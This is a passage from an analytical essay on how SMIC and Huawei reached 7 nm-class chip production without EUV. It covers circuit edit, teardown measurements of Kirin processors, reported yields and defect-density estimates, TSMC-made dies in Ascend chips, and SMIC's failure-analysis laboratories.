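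Circuit edit usually involves thinning the silicon from the back of the chip. In the newest designs, which get their power from the back, this destroys the power connections, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips aren't powered from the back, so they don't pose this problem.

### Why Huawei would want it, and what it could do instead

Design errors still get through modern checking software, according to the 2025 tutorial. HiSilicon had particular reason to expect some because it had designed its best chips for TSMC's processes, and moving to SMIC presumably meant new layouts.

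EAG estimates that another round of wafers costs $5 million to $10 million and takes six to eight weeks, while an edit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes hours. EAG sells edits, so these figures probably describe favorable cases, but the gap is wide enough that edits would make sense even if EAG greatly overstated it. If one correction in four turned out to be wrong, testing each by edit would save an average of $1.25 million to $2.5 million and about two weeks per correction, minus the cost of the edits. Those savings would justify paying for edits even if several attempts failed.

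Huawei's costs could be higher. Because SMIC relies on multipatterning, one correction may require more than one new mask. Test wafers also use capacity that SMIC could use to make chips for sale.

The closest parallel to HiSilicon may be Amazon's Annapurna Labs, which also designs advanced chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Annapurna found circuit edit useful enough to do its own research on it. Amazon says the work lets its engineers improve designs more cheaply and quickly.

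However, Huawei had other ways to find and fix design errors. Simulation uses software to calculate how the circuit will behave, and it catches many errors before manufacturing. It is slow for a whole processor, and EAG notes that simulation models may be imperfect for complex designs. Emulation loads the logic onto reprogrammable hardware, which runs fast enough to start real software. This exposes many logic errors, but emulation is poor at revealing faults that depend on voltage or exact wire delays.

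Designers often scatter spare cells, extra gates that do nothing at first, across a chip so that they can fix errors found in the first samples. If a correction needs another gate, they can connect a spare by changing only the metal masks and keeping the transistor masks. A factory can shorten the wait further by setting aside wafers on which it has already built the transistors. In circuit edit, the operator can also connect a spare cell with the ion beam, but HiSilicon could skip that step, go straight to the revised metal masks, and accept the risk that the correction is wrong.

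At least about 56 weeks passed between SMIC's first 7 nm-class mining chips and the Mate60 Pro. If each revision took SMIC 12 to 16 weeks, twice EAG's estimate, there was time for three or four, and for more if HiSilicon had samples earlier. HiSilicon could therefore have produced a working Kirin processor through skilled circuit edit, through careful simulation and a few extra revisions, or from a design that was nearly right the first time.

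### Evidence of circuit edit in China

Mainland companies sell circuit edit as a service. 胜科纳米 (2026), a Suzhou company known in English as Wintech Nano, analyzes chips for outside customers and lists circuit modification among its services in its annual report. The company also says in the report that its analysis of advanced processes extends to 3 nm, but it doesn't claim to edit 3 nm chips, and its 3 nm work could consist entirely of slicing and imaging. The summary of the report doesn't specify a process generation for circuit modification or name Huawei as a customer.

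Revenue figures don't settle the matter either. *胜科纳米（688757.SH）*, a brokerage note (周 and 赵, 2025), attributes nearly 80 percent of Wintech Nano's revenue in the first half of 2024 to advanced processes. Wintech Nano's own report counts processes below 28 nm as advanced. If the analysts use the same cutoff, much of that revenue could come from chips far less dense than those made with SMIC's N+2 process. The customers named in the note include the American companies Qualcomm and Broadcom.

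*HYLITE100F FIB 说明* (2026), a job sheet from the Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing, asks an ion-beam operator to remove the protective coating at ten places on each of three chips, reach the top layer of metal and grow contact pads there. Each pad is 50 micrometers on a side, wide enough to cover 1,250 of the densest wires on a 7 nm-class chip. The sheet is good evidence of demand for chip modification in China, but the work is far coarser than correcting a circuit inside a modern processor.

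Chinese laboratories also have ion-beam instruments and some skill at precise work with them. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Dual-beam focused ion beam system(FIB)* describes a machine for depositing, cutting and etching at micrometer to nanometer scale. CIQTEK, a Chinese instrument maker, says it has prepared samples from 5 nm chips for electron microscopy with their fins intact. That takes precise control of the beam, but unlike an edited chip, the sample doesn't have to work afterwards.

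None of these documents ties a circuit edit in mainland China to a process at 16 nm or below. A HiSilicon or SMIC paper that showed an edited chip, named the process and reported the retest would be much stronger evidence. Huawei or a contractor can plausibly make such edits, since engineers elsewhere have demonstrated them at 7 nm and the savings are large. But this part of the inference rests on that plausibility, and SMIC's production does little to strengthen it. HiSilicon already had 7 nm chips from TSMC in 2018, so if its engineers can edit chips this dense, they may have learned how before SMIC could make them.

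## What teardowns of SMIC-made chips show

Step 2 of the inference is that SMIC and Huawei have production at this level. The companies disclose little about it, so the best public evidence comes from outside laboratories that buy Huawei's phones, take out the processors and measure them.

### How a laboratory identifies a process

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying clients, examined the Mate60 Pro in 2023 and reached its first conclusion within about 24 hours. In these phones a memory package sits on top of the processor, so analysts remove the memory, extract the processor die and photograph it to see its size and how its blocks are arranged. The phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, measured 107 square millimeters, 2 percent larger than the earlier Kirin 9000, and features on the die convinced TechInsights that SMIC had made it.

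Analysts identify a chip's manufacturing process by measuring pitches, the distances from a point on one repeating feature to the same point on the next. The most useful are the pitches of the fins, the gates that switch the transistors on and off, and the lowest metal wires. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9000S had finer features than SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser ones than any 5 nm process the company had seen. Further measurements placed it at 7 nm.

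Analysts need cross-sections to see the finest features, and they cut them in two directions because successive metal layers run at right angles to each other. A cut across the fins shows the even-numbered metal layers end-on, and a cut across the gates shows the odd-numbered ones. The cross-sections also show the height of the standard cells, the small blocks of equal height that designers arrange in rows to build logic. Shorter cells let designers fit more rows on a die.

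Analysts who don't have a chip's layout can misidentify the part they have cut. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company with a new teardown laboratory, sliced what it thought was graphics logic in Huawei's Kirin 9030. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like an unfamiliar kind of logic cell. A chemical analysis showed that the cut had gone through adjacent memory.

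The laboratory also measured a chip made on TSMC's N6 process, whose dimensions are better known, and the results give an idea of its measurement error. It found a fin pitch of 34 nanometers, where the usual figure for that process family is 33, and a wire pitch of about 43 nanometers, which it believes is really 40. Ahmad and Wagner ask readers to treat the smallest dimensions as approximate because they come from a handful of cuts.

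Outside laboratories can learn more than a chip's dimensions. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* reports electrical measurements of transistors inside one of the processor's cores. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the hundreds of steps used to manufacture the chip.

### From N+2 to N+3

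TechInsights identified the Kirin 9000S process as N+2. It was the first process TechInsights had found at a Chinese foundry that reached this density without EUV and supported everything a phone processor needs, including on-chip memory. Huawei kept using N+2. Wccftech, a technology news site, quotes TechInsights' finding that the 2024 Kirin 9020 had the same minimum features, wiring and critical dimensions as the Kirin 9000S.

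In May 2025 Huawei launched a laptop with a processor called the Kirin X90, which was rumored to use a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that SMIC had again used its N+2 process. TechInsights thought SMIC probably could not yet produce a 5 nm equivalent at scale. One laptop is weak evidence for that, since Huawei could have designed the X90 for the older process while SMIC prepared the next one.

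The next chip, the Kirin 9030, appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones before the end of 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as an N+3 chip and called the process a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. In March 2026, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) examined the chip's structure and materials. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed the complete set of lithography masks.

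TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers, so the most complete public figures come from SemiAnalysis. The table gives them in nanometers, except for density. Most of the N+2 values follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Lowest metal (M0) pitch | about 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
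| M1 pitch | about 42 | 38 | about 57 |
| M2 pitch | about 42 | 40 | about 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | about 40 |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 (calculated) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The two laboratories' results agree where they can be compared. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9000S uses cells six wiring tracks high, and SemiAnalysis's figures for N+2 give the same height (252 / 42 = 6).

Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has an N+3 computing die bonded to an N+2 die that holds the cache memory, according to a teardown from October 2026. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the video channel Geekerwan paid a laboratory to slice the chip open. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. If the identification is right, SMIC can now make two dies on different processes with copper contacts that align precisely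 enough to bond.

### Why N+3 is not a 5 nm process

The density figures are not a count of all the transistors on the chip. SemiAnalysis uses a standard formula that combines two common cells:

density = 0.6 × (4 / A₁) + 0.4 × (n / A₂)

A₁ is the area of a NAND gate, which has four transistors. A₂ is the area of a scan flip-flop, a storage cell in a scan chain, which has n transistors. Both areas grow with the gate pitch times the cell height. That product is 5 percent smaller on N+3 than on N6, which matches the 5 percent difference in density. It is 18 percent smaller on N+3 than on N+2, and the table's figure of about 93 million transistors per square millimeter for N+2 is based on that difference.

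Density figures calculated by different methods are not comparable. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* gives Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro as about 155 million transistors per square millimeter, over a third higher than SemiAnalysis's figure for the same chip.

By SemiAnalysis's measure, N+3 is comparable to N6, TSMC's refinement of its 7 nm generation. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process with 137.8 million transistors per square millimeter would match TSMC's N5 or Samsung's SF4. N+3's density is about 18 percent lower than that. TechInsights also found, from its own measurements, that N+3 is significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

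N+3 also keeps N+2's M3 pitch, its two thick layers at the top of the chip, and its ratio of three M1 wires to every two gates. But SMIC tightened the gate pitch as well as the wiring. SemiAnalysis found that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5 percent, as much as the cell height. These measurements contradict the earlier Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, which took TechInsights' wording in December 2025 to mean that the transistors' basic geometry had hardly changed.

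The comparison with Intel that made headlines in 2026 concerns only the lowest layer of wires, which are spaced 32.5 nanometers apart in N+3 and 36 nanometers apart in Intel's Panther Lake processors, made on its newer 18A process. Intel can use the looser spacing because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* notes that 18A also supports a 32-nanometer pitch. Overall, N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the densest version of 18A.

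SMIC's customers are further behind in speed and power consumption than in density. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, and draws 1 watt compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to SMIC's process and partly to Huawei's core designs, so it doesn't measure SMIC's skill alone.

### More patterning, more kinds of defect

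SMIC needed more complicated patterning to achieve the extra density. A single DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nanometers apart at the closest. To halve that spacing, a factory can print a row of lines, coat them with a thin film, etch the film away everywhere except on the lines' side walls, and then remove the printed lines, leaving two strips of film for each one. This is called self-aligned double patterning, and SMIC's M1 and M2 layers, with line spacings of 38 and 40 nanometers, are at its limit.

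The 32.5-nanometer M0 layer is beyond that edge, so Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC repeats the film step to get four lines from every printed one. They think it makes the fins the same way, dividing a printed pitch of 128 nanometers by four to get 32. Two schemes fitted the fin spacings in the CPU core, but only this one explained well the pattern in a memory cell that the laboratory had cut by accident.

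Each additional step can introduce its own errors. Film thickness sets the widths of the lines and gaps, so a small error in thickness repeats across the whole wafer. The M0 wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometers wide, with gaps of roughly 10 nanometers between them. If an error narrows every other gap, neighboring wires may touch. The films also form long continuous lines, which the factory has to cut into separate wires using further masks. A misplaced cut can leave two wires joined or break a good one.

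Alignment is particularly difficult for SMIC. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an accuracy of 1.6 nanometers for the printing machines that the Dutch manufacturer ASML is still allowed to sell to China, and less than 1 nanometer for its latest DUV model. An error of 1.6 nanometers is about a sixth of an M0 gap. SMIC may also own better machines that it bought before the restrictions tightened in 2023.

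The other ways SMIC saved space also carry risks. N+3's fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and tall, thin fins are more fragile. Unlike N6, N+3 places the contacts to the gates directly above the working part of the transistor, so a slightly misplaced contact can short to its neighbor. The M0 trenches narrow toward the bottom, and the factory has to fill them with copper without leaving a void.

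Wafer inspection can catch misalignment and uneven line widths, but a void at the bottom of a trench or a short beneath a contact is much harder to find without a cross-section. Tom's Hardware adds that transistors tend to lose performance gradually as a process drifts, while yield in the wiring can drop suddenly once errors exceed the margin.

All of this assumes that SMIC did not use EUV, which the cross-sections cannot prove. Ahmad and Wagner say that they can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but cannot tell which wavelength printed a layer. But a factory with EUV would have little reason to use quadruple patterning at this pitch, so the measurements are consistent with SMIC lacking EUV, as one would expect under the export controls.

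### Signs of repeated correction

Teardowns make the central claim of step 2 very hard to dispute. Laboratories bought the phones and found 7 nm-class processors in them. Between August 2023 and December 2025, SMIC replaced one working process with a denser one and got it into commercial products. It changed the gates, the cells and at least three metal layers. The etching and filling settings for a 40-nanometer pitch would have needed adjustment for a 32.5-nanometer pitch, so SMIC very likely went through several rounds of correction.

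The memory cells are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis found that N+2's cells were larger than those of comparable 7 nm-class processes and that N+3's are about 19 percent smaller than N+2's. Memory cells are among the densest circuits on a chip, so a manufacturer that doesn't yet trust its process may make them larger at first and shrink them later. SMIC could also have chosen the larger cells for other reasons.

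Ahmad and Wagner also report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, though this is news rather than a teardown result. If that is correct, SMIC must understand the processes well enough to teach them to another company. That would be difficult if SMIC had developed them by trial and error and kept few records of why the changes worked.

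Teardowns found the same N+2 process from the Kirin 9000S to the X90, which is harder to interpret than a visible change. SMIC may have learned very little in that time, or it may have greatly improved its yield by cleaning machines and tuning recipes, which can be done without changing any pitch.

### What a finished chip leaves out

Huawei puts only working processors in its phones, so a teardown doesn't show what share of SMIC's dies work. The Kirin 9030 has an area of about 140 square millimeters. About 76 percent of dies that size would work at a defect density of 0.2 per square centimeter, and about 25 percent at a density of 1, according to the simple yield formula. Analysts who bought a phone could not tell which defect density its processor's wafer had, or how many wafers SMIC had scrapped before it.

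TechInsights' own comments on N+3 show how little its measurements reveal about yield. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy as expecting N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tight metal pitch. *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), which TechInsights published a week after announcing the process, refers to N+3's "rapid maturity." Krishnamurthy's expectation is reasonable given the patterning, and the sale of N+3 chips in shops is some evidence of maturity, but neither is a measurement of yield.

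Huawei also sells a Kirin 9030 with fewer active cores than the Pro, according to Tom's Hardware. Chipmakers often create such versions to use dies with one faulty core, but they also do it to offer a cheaper phone, so this version is weak evidence of how many faulty dies SMIC produces.

The laboratory work of finding faults leaves even less trace in a finished chip, because the dies that engineers cut open or rewire are not the ones Huawei puts in its phones. A Kirin 9030 would look the same whether SMIC's own staff, a hired laboratory or a foreign equipment supplier found the faults, no matter which instruments they used.

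## Reported yields and output

The widely repeated yield figures for SMIC's 7 nm-class processes come from unnamed sources, bank analysts and online tipsters, not from SMIC or Huawei. Those giving the figures often don't say which chip they mean, which matters because yield depends heavily on die size.

### The claims in date order

After the Mate60 Pro appeared in August 2023, some commentators put SMIC's yield at only 10 percent. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called that number nonsense. Their contacts in China had told them that N+2 had a defect density of about 0.14 per square centimeter, roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6. They admitted that this was hearsay, but they also noted that the transistors and lower wires looked clean in TechInsights' images and that forum posts suggested Mate60 Pros performed similarly. Phones tend to vary more when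 a manufacturer is short of working chips, because it accepts slow ones along with fast ones. Patel, Ahmad and Xie did not know the parametric yield, the share of chips that also meet their speed and power targets.

The best-known yield figure comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the newspaper reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, was aiming for 60 percent, and had made its Ascend line profitable for the first time. The original sentence, quoted by Wccftech, cites "two people with knowledge of the matter" and gives the yield of Huawei's "latest AI chips" without specifying whether a chip is one die or a finished package.

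Wccftech applied the figure to the Ascend 910C, which contains two dies of the type used in the older 910B. But the Financial Times also reported that Huawei produced no 910Cs in 2024. The 20 percent figure must therefore describe the 910B or trial runs of the 910C, and the two figures in the reported rise may refer to different products.

In a translated article from the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, carried by SemiWiki (2025), an analyst at Kiwoom Securities forecast that SMIC's "5 nm" process would yield around 30 percent, a third of TSMC's figure. SMIC had not yet started mass production. Around mid-2025 a tipster on the Chinese social network Weibo claimed a yield of 60 to 70 percent. Sohail, in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, reports that another leaker's source accused the tipster of inventing the figure. Both claims presumably refer to N+3,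 which is not a 5 nm process. Products with N+3 chips went on sale only at the end of 2025.

Morgan Stanley was less optimistic than the Financial Times' sources, expecting a 30 percent yield for the 910B in 2025 and 70 percent by 2027. *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* (Zafar, 2025) relies on a snippet of the bank's report that circulated on social media, so its secondhand figures need care. It gives SMIC's 2025 revenue from these chips as 58.5 million yuan, which would pay for only 1,170 chips at the quoted price of 50,000 yuan, so the units are presumably wrong.

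The companies' announcements from the second half of 2026 give sales figures but no yields. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter, but SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the surge mostly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs. Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, which Zhao credited to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026). If Huawei pays SMIC by the wafer, defective Ascend dies reduce Huawei's profit, not SMIC's.

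### From yield to defect density

Rearranging the simple yield formula gives D = −ln(Y) / A. The table applies this to the claims about AI chips, assuming each refers to single dies of 665 mm². The third column allows for clustered defects, with c = 2. The last two columns use the simple formula to estimate the same process's yield on smaller dies.

| Claim for a 665 mm² die | D, simple formula | D, clustered | Yield at 107 mm² (Kirin 9000S) | Yield at 400 mm² (Ascend 950 die) |
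|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, early 2024, unnamed sources | 0.24 | 0.37 | 77% | 38% |
| 40%, early 2025, unnamed sources | 0.14 | 0.17 | 86% | 58% |
| 30%, 2025, Morgan Stanley estimate | 0.18 | 0.25 | 82% | 48% |
| 70%, 2027, Morgan Stanley forecast | 0.05 | 0.06 | 94% | 81% |

The 40 percent claim implies the same defect density that Patel and colleagues had heard in 2023. If both are right, the 20 percent yield reported for early 2024 is hard to explain, because SMIC's defect density would have had to rise and then fall again. Perhaps the 2023 rumor was too optimistic, or perhaps many AI chips failed for reasons other than random defects, such as a layout flaw or excessive power use.

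The estimates also depend on what the sources counted. If 40 percent was the share of finished 910Cs that worked, and nobody had tested the dies before packaging, then about 63 percent of dies worked and D was 0.07. This is an extreme case, because manufacturers normally test dies first. If the 40 percent figure instead combined die yield with the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for these chips, D was about 0.10.

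Die size matters even more for the "5 nm" claims. A 30 percent yield would imply a defect density (D) of 0.86 on a 140 mm² phone processor, but only 0.18 on a 665 mm² die. The tipster's yield of 60 to 70 percent, if it referred to phone processors, would imply a D between 0.25 and 0.36, which is a higher defect density than that of a process yielding 40 percent on the large AI die.

Even if yield did double from 20 to 40 percent, that would not have required exceptional laboratory work. Defect density would have had to fall by 43 percent under the simple formula, or by 53 percent if defects cluster. Correcting a single layout flaw would also have doubled yield if that flaw had been ruining half the dies.

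### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C undermines both the yield figures and the production totals. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. News reports in early 2025 still described the 910C as made entirely by SMIC. China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting that a third party had TSMC make Huawei designs, according to the policy journal American Affairs, but the listing neither confirms nor refutes that claim.

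Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many dies came from those wafers, but a rough calculation shows how much the wafers matter. If each cost $10,000, the money would have bought 50,000 of them. Each wafer holds 78 of the large dies, according to Morgan Stanley's figures. At half of SMIC's rumored 2023 defect density, about 63 percent would work, giving roughly 2.4 million working dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025. Those contain 1.5 million dies, and Huawei would have needed 1.9 million to allow for packaging losses.

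TSMC could therefore have supplied every die in those chips, or about 85 percent of the dies if wafers cost $15,000 each. By most accounts SMIC did make Ascend dies in this period, but the sales totals don't show how many, so a strict count should not credit SMIC with any 910-series chips from these years.

The TSMC dies might also explain the reported rise in yield. If the Financial Times' sources counted all the dies that went through Huawei's production, and SMIC's own yield was still 20 percent, the average would have reached 40 percent when TSMC dies, with a yield of 63 percent, made up a little under half of the total. There is no evidence that the sources counted this way, but the figure was published just as Huawei was working through its TSMC stock.

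### How much SMIC produces

The 2026 figures are easier to attribute to SMIC. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, including about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Each 950 needs two N+3 computing dies, which TSMC's 7 nm wafers cannot provide. SMIC would therefore have to deliver 2.1 million working dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. That would be mass production, but the forecast rests partly on estimates of memory supply.

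An output of 2.7 million dies a year is also consistent with a wide range of yields. About 143 such dies fit on a wafer, so SMIC could reach that output with 3,500 wafers a month at a 45 percent yield, 7,800 at 20 percent, or 15,600 at 10 percent. 3dtested, a technology site, gives a projection of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2026. Huawei can also increase output by adding wafers instead of improving yield. Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia's dependency* (2025) relays a Financial Times report of one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026.

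High prices make this strategy affordable. If a 910B sells for 50,000 yuan and the yield is 30 percent, the working chips from one wafer would sell for more than a million yuan, though Huawei also has to pay for packaging and memory. The Ascend line's profitability is therefore poor evidence of a good yield.

Analysts disagree about what limits output. Epoch AI thinks it is high-bandwidth memory. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) and the Russian news item *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026) point to SMIC's manufacturing capacity. The Russian item also reports that Huawei has dropped plans to sell its new AI chips widely abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. If memory is the limit, Ascend output is weak evidence of SMIC's yield. Even a shortage of dies could result from either too few machines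 or too many defects.

Phone chips provide a firmer lower limit on yield. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million Kirin-based products since 2023, as Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) report. That averages about 2.6 million a month from August 2023. At about 500 dies per wafer, making that many chips with a 10 percent yield would have taken about 53,000 wafers a month for three years, more than the 45,000 that 3dtested gives for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The total is Huawei's own figure and may include some older chips, but the 10 percent claim looks very hard to sustain. A 30 percent yield would have required about 18,000 wafers a month, which these figures don't rule out.

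AI chips compete with phone processors for those wafers. *Competition Heats Up in AI Chips* cites a Reuters report that Huawei held back production of the processor for a popular phone to make more AI chips. At a defect density of 0.14 per cm², a wafer yields about 430 working phone processors or 31 working 910-series dies, so Huawei gives up about 14 phone processors for each Ascend die.

### Why Huawei chose smaller dies

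Huawei gave up 40 percent of the 910C's computing area by choosing smaller dies for the Ascend 950. In return, each wafer would provide about 90 percent more working silicon at a defect density of 0.24, 44 percent more at 0.14, and 15 percent more at 0.05. The tradeoff makes most sense if Huawei expected a defect density well above 0.05, which supports Epoch AI's view that yield was the likely reason for the smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* similarly argues that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields.

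This is useful evidence because Huawei knows SMIC's yields and had money at stake. But it reflects the yields Huawei expected when it settled the design, while N+3 was new, rather than what SMIC achieves now. N+3's higher density also limited the loss in transistor capacity per die, compared with the 910C, to about 27 percent instead of 40 percent. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, should be more informative. Epoch AI expects it to use N+3 again and to get its extra performance from larger dies, more dies or both. If Huawei returns to large dies on N+3, it probably trusts the yield.

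Yield also matters for Huawei's plans for stacked chips, because a stack of two dies works only if both do. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a 137 mm² Kirin die and calculates that about half of two-die stacks would work, compared with about 1 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. In June 2026, the Financial Times article *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* still listed yield among the open questions for stacked phone chips. Huawei says the stacked Kirin 9050 is now in mass production, while Ascend chips will not use stacking until 2030.

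### Can another factory learn from SMIC?

In March 2026, Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency* cited four people who said that Huali, a subsidiary of China's second-largest contract chipmaker, Hua Hong, was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai. Three of them said Huawei was helping. The plant, Fab 6, makes 22 and 28 nm chips and began research on 7 nm only in 2025. Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was using the line for a prototype.

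Reuters could not determine how Huali had reached test production at 7 nm or how efficient its production was. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) calls it plausible that Huali is adopting SMIC's process, which fits the government-directed licensing that Ahmad and Wagner report. Huali went from 22 nm to test production at 7 nm within about a year, so it very likely received much of the process from somebody else.

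However, a company can copy a process without acquiring the skill that produced it. Huali's engineers could copy the film thicknesses, etching times and layout rules that SMIC's engineers worked out by analyzing failures, and still struggle with faults that SMIC never met. They will probably meet some, especially if they use Chinese machines where SMIC used foreign ones. If Huali's first large dies yield about as well as SMIC's, the knowledge is written down and transferable, but if Huali has to repeat the climb from 20 percent, much of it is known only to SMIC's staff. Huawei's involvement suggests that it has process engineers worth consulting even though it doesn't officially run chip factories, but Reuters does not say what they contributed.

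### What a low yield would mean

If SMIC's yield on large dies really is only 30 or 40 percent, its engineers may be poor at finding faults, or they may find the faults but be unable to remove them. In the second case, the remaining defects would come from printing each layer several times on machines that align less precisely than the best ones.

Lithography is a weak explanation for N+2's defect density. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC raised its first 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month, at very high yield, with an ASML machine that SMIC could still buy in 2023. SMIC had less help from suppliers and fewer wafers to learn from, but the machine alone cannot account for a defect density two or three times TSMC's. Lithography is a much better explanation for N+3, whose lowest wires seem to need quadruple patterning where TSMC's N6 needs only double. Even if a first-rate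 laboratory traced every short on those wires to misalignment, only a better machine could fix the problem.

Yields for two die sizes on the same process would help to separate these explanations. Let S be the share of dies that escape systematic flaws, so that Y = S × e^(−A × D). Two yields are then enough to solve for both unknowns:

D = ln(Y₁ / Y₂) / (A₂ − A₁).

If, for example, 60 percent of Kirin 9030 dies and 40 percent of Ascend 950 dies worked, D would be about 0.16 and S about 75 percent, meaning that a quarter of dies failed for reasons unrelated to size. Engineers who are good at failure analysis should be able to eliminate most of these failures within a few revisions. If the failures persisted for years, that would suggest the engineers are not good at it. The method is approximate because the two designs could contain different flaws.

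SMIC's failure records would be even better evidence of whether the process or the laboratory is the problem. If most failures had a known cause and the causes were concentrated in the multipatterned layers, the process would be the problem. A large share of unexplained failures, or the same fault returning in lot after lot, would suggest the problem is the laboratory. SMIC almost certainly keeps such records, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. In 2024 China's semiconductor industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry, according to American Affairs.

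## Who did the analysis: Chinese papers and patents, and foreign help

Step 3 of the inference is that people and laboratories China can direct did the analysis in China. A finished chip contains no evidence of who examined the faulty ones, but engineers sometimes publish such work under their own and their employer's names. Their papers show that SMIC and HiSilicon had capable laboratories years before the Mate60 Pro. However, the papers become scarce before the 7 nm generation, and they don't establish how much foreign engineers and equipment makers contributed.

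### SMIC's laboratories before 7 nm

In November 2009, SMIC engineers told an international failure-analysis conference why a 65 nm memory circuit had failed. *A Transistor Level Failure Analysis Via Nano-Probing and Junction Stain TEM* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2009) traced the failure to a missing implant, the light dose of dopant (foreign atoms that make silicon conduct better) that manufacturers normally add beside a transistor's gate. An inconspicuous flaw in the spacer, the insulating wall along the gate, had caused the defect.

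Such a fault is hard to see because dopant atoms are a tiny fraction of the silicon and barely change how it looks under an electron microscope. SMIC's engineers therefore used nanoprobing to find the abnormal transistor, then cut a slice through it and stained the slice with a chemical that etches doped and undoped silicon at different rates, which made the outline of the doped region visible. All eight authors worked for SMIC in Beijing or Shanghai, so by 2009 SMIC's own staff could trace a fault to a single transistor and explain it from a cross-section.

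Other conference records suggest that this was routine work. ASM International's author page *Ms. May Yang* places her in the "Analysis Lab" of SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. One of her papers again used nanoprobing and a stain, this time to trace a shift in transistors' turn-on voltage to dopant that had spread too far. An "M. Yang" at SMIC Beijing also co-wrote the 2009 paper, so the laboratory probably kept at least some of its people. ASM International's *Mrs. Shuqing Duan* (2014) lists three papers from SMIC's Shanghai site on preparing slices for the electron microscope, including one on making the preparation more productive. A laboratory has little reason to work on that unless it prepares a lot of slices. SMIC later developed and produced its 7 nm-class chips in Shanghai.

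SMIC bought better instruments as its processes shrank. According to DCG Systems' *SMIC selects nProber nanoprobing system to accelerate advanced technology development* (2014), SMIC bought the first nProber in China, an American instrument that touches eight needles to a chip under an electron microscope. SMIC wanted it for measuring single transistors and memory cells at 28 nm and beyond. The densest process it offered customers at the time was 40 nm, so it was equipping the laboratory before the process was ready, as one would expect of a company that relies on failure analysis to improve its yields. The announcement is advertising, but it quotes a named SMIC engineer, and a false claim about a customer would be easy to expose.

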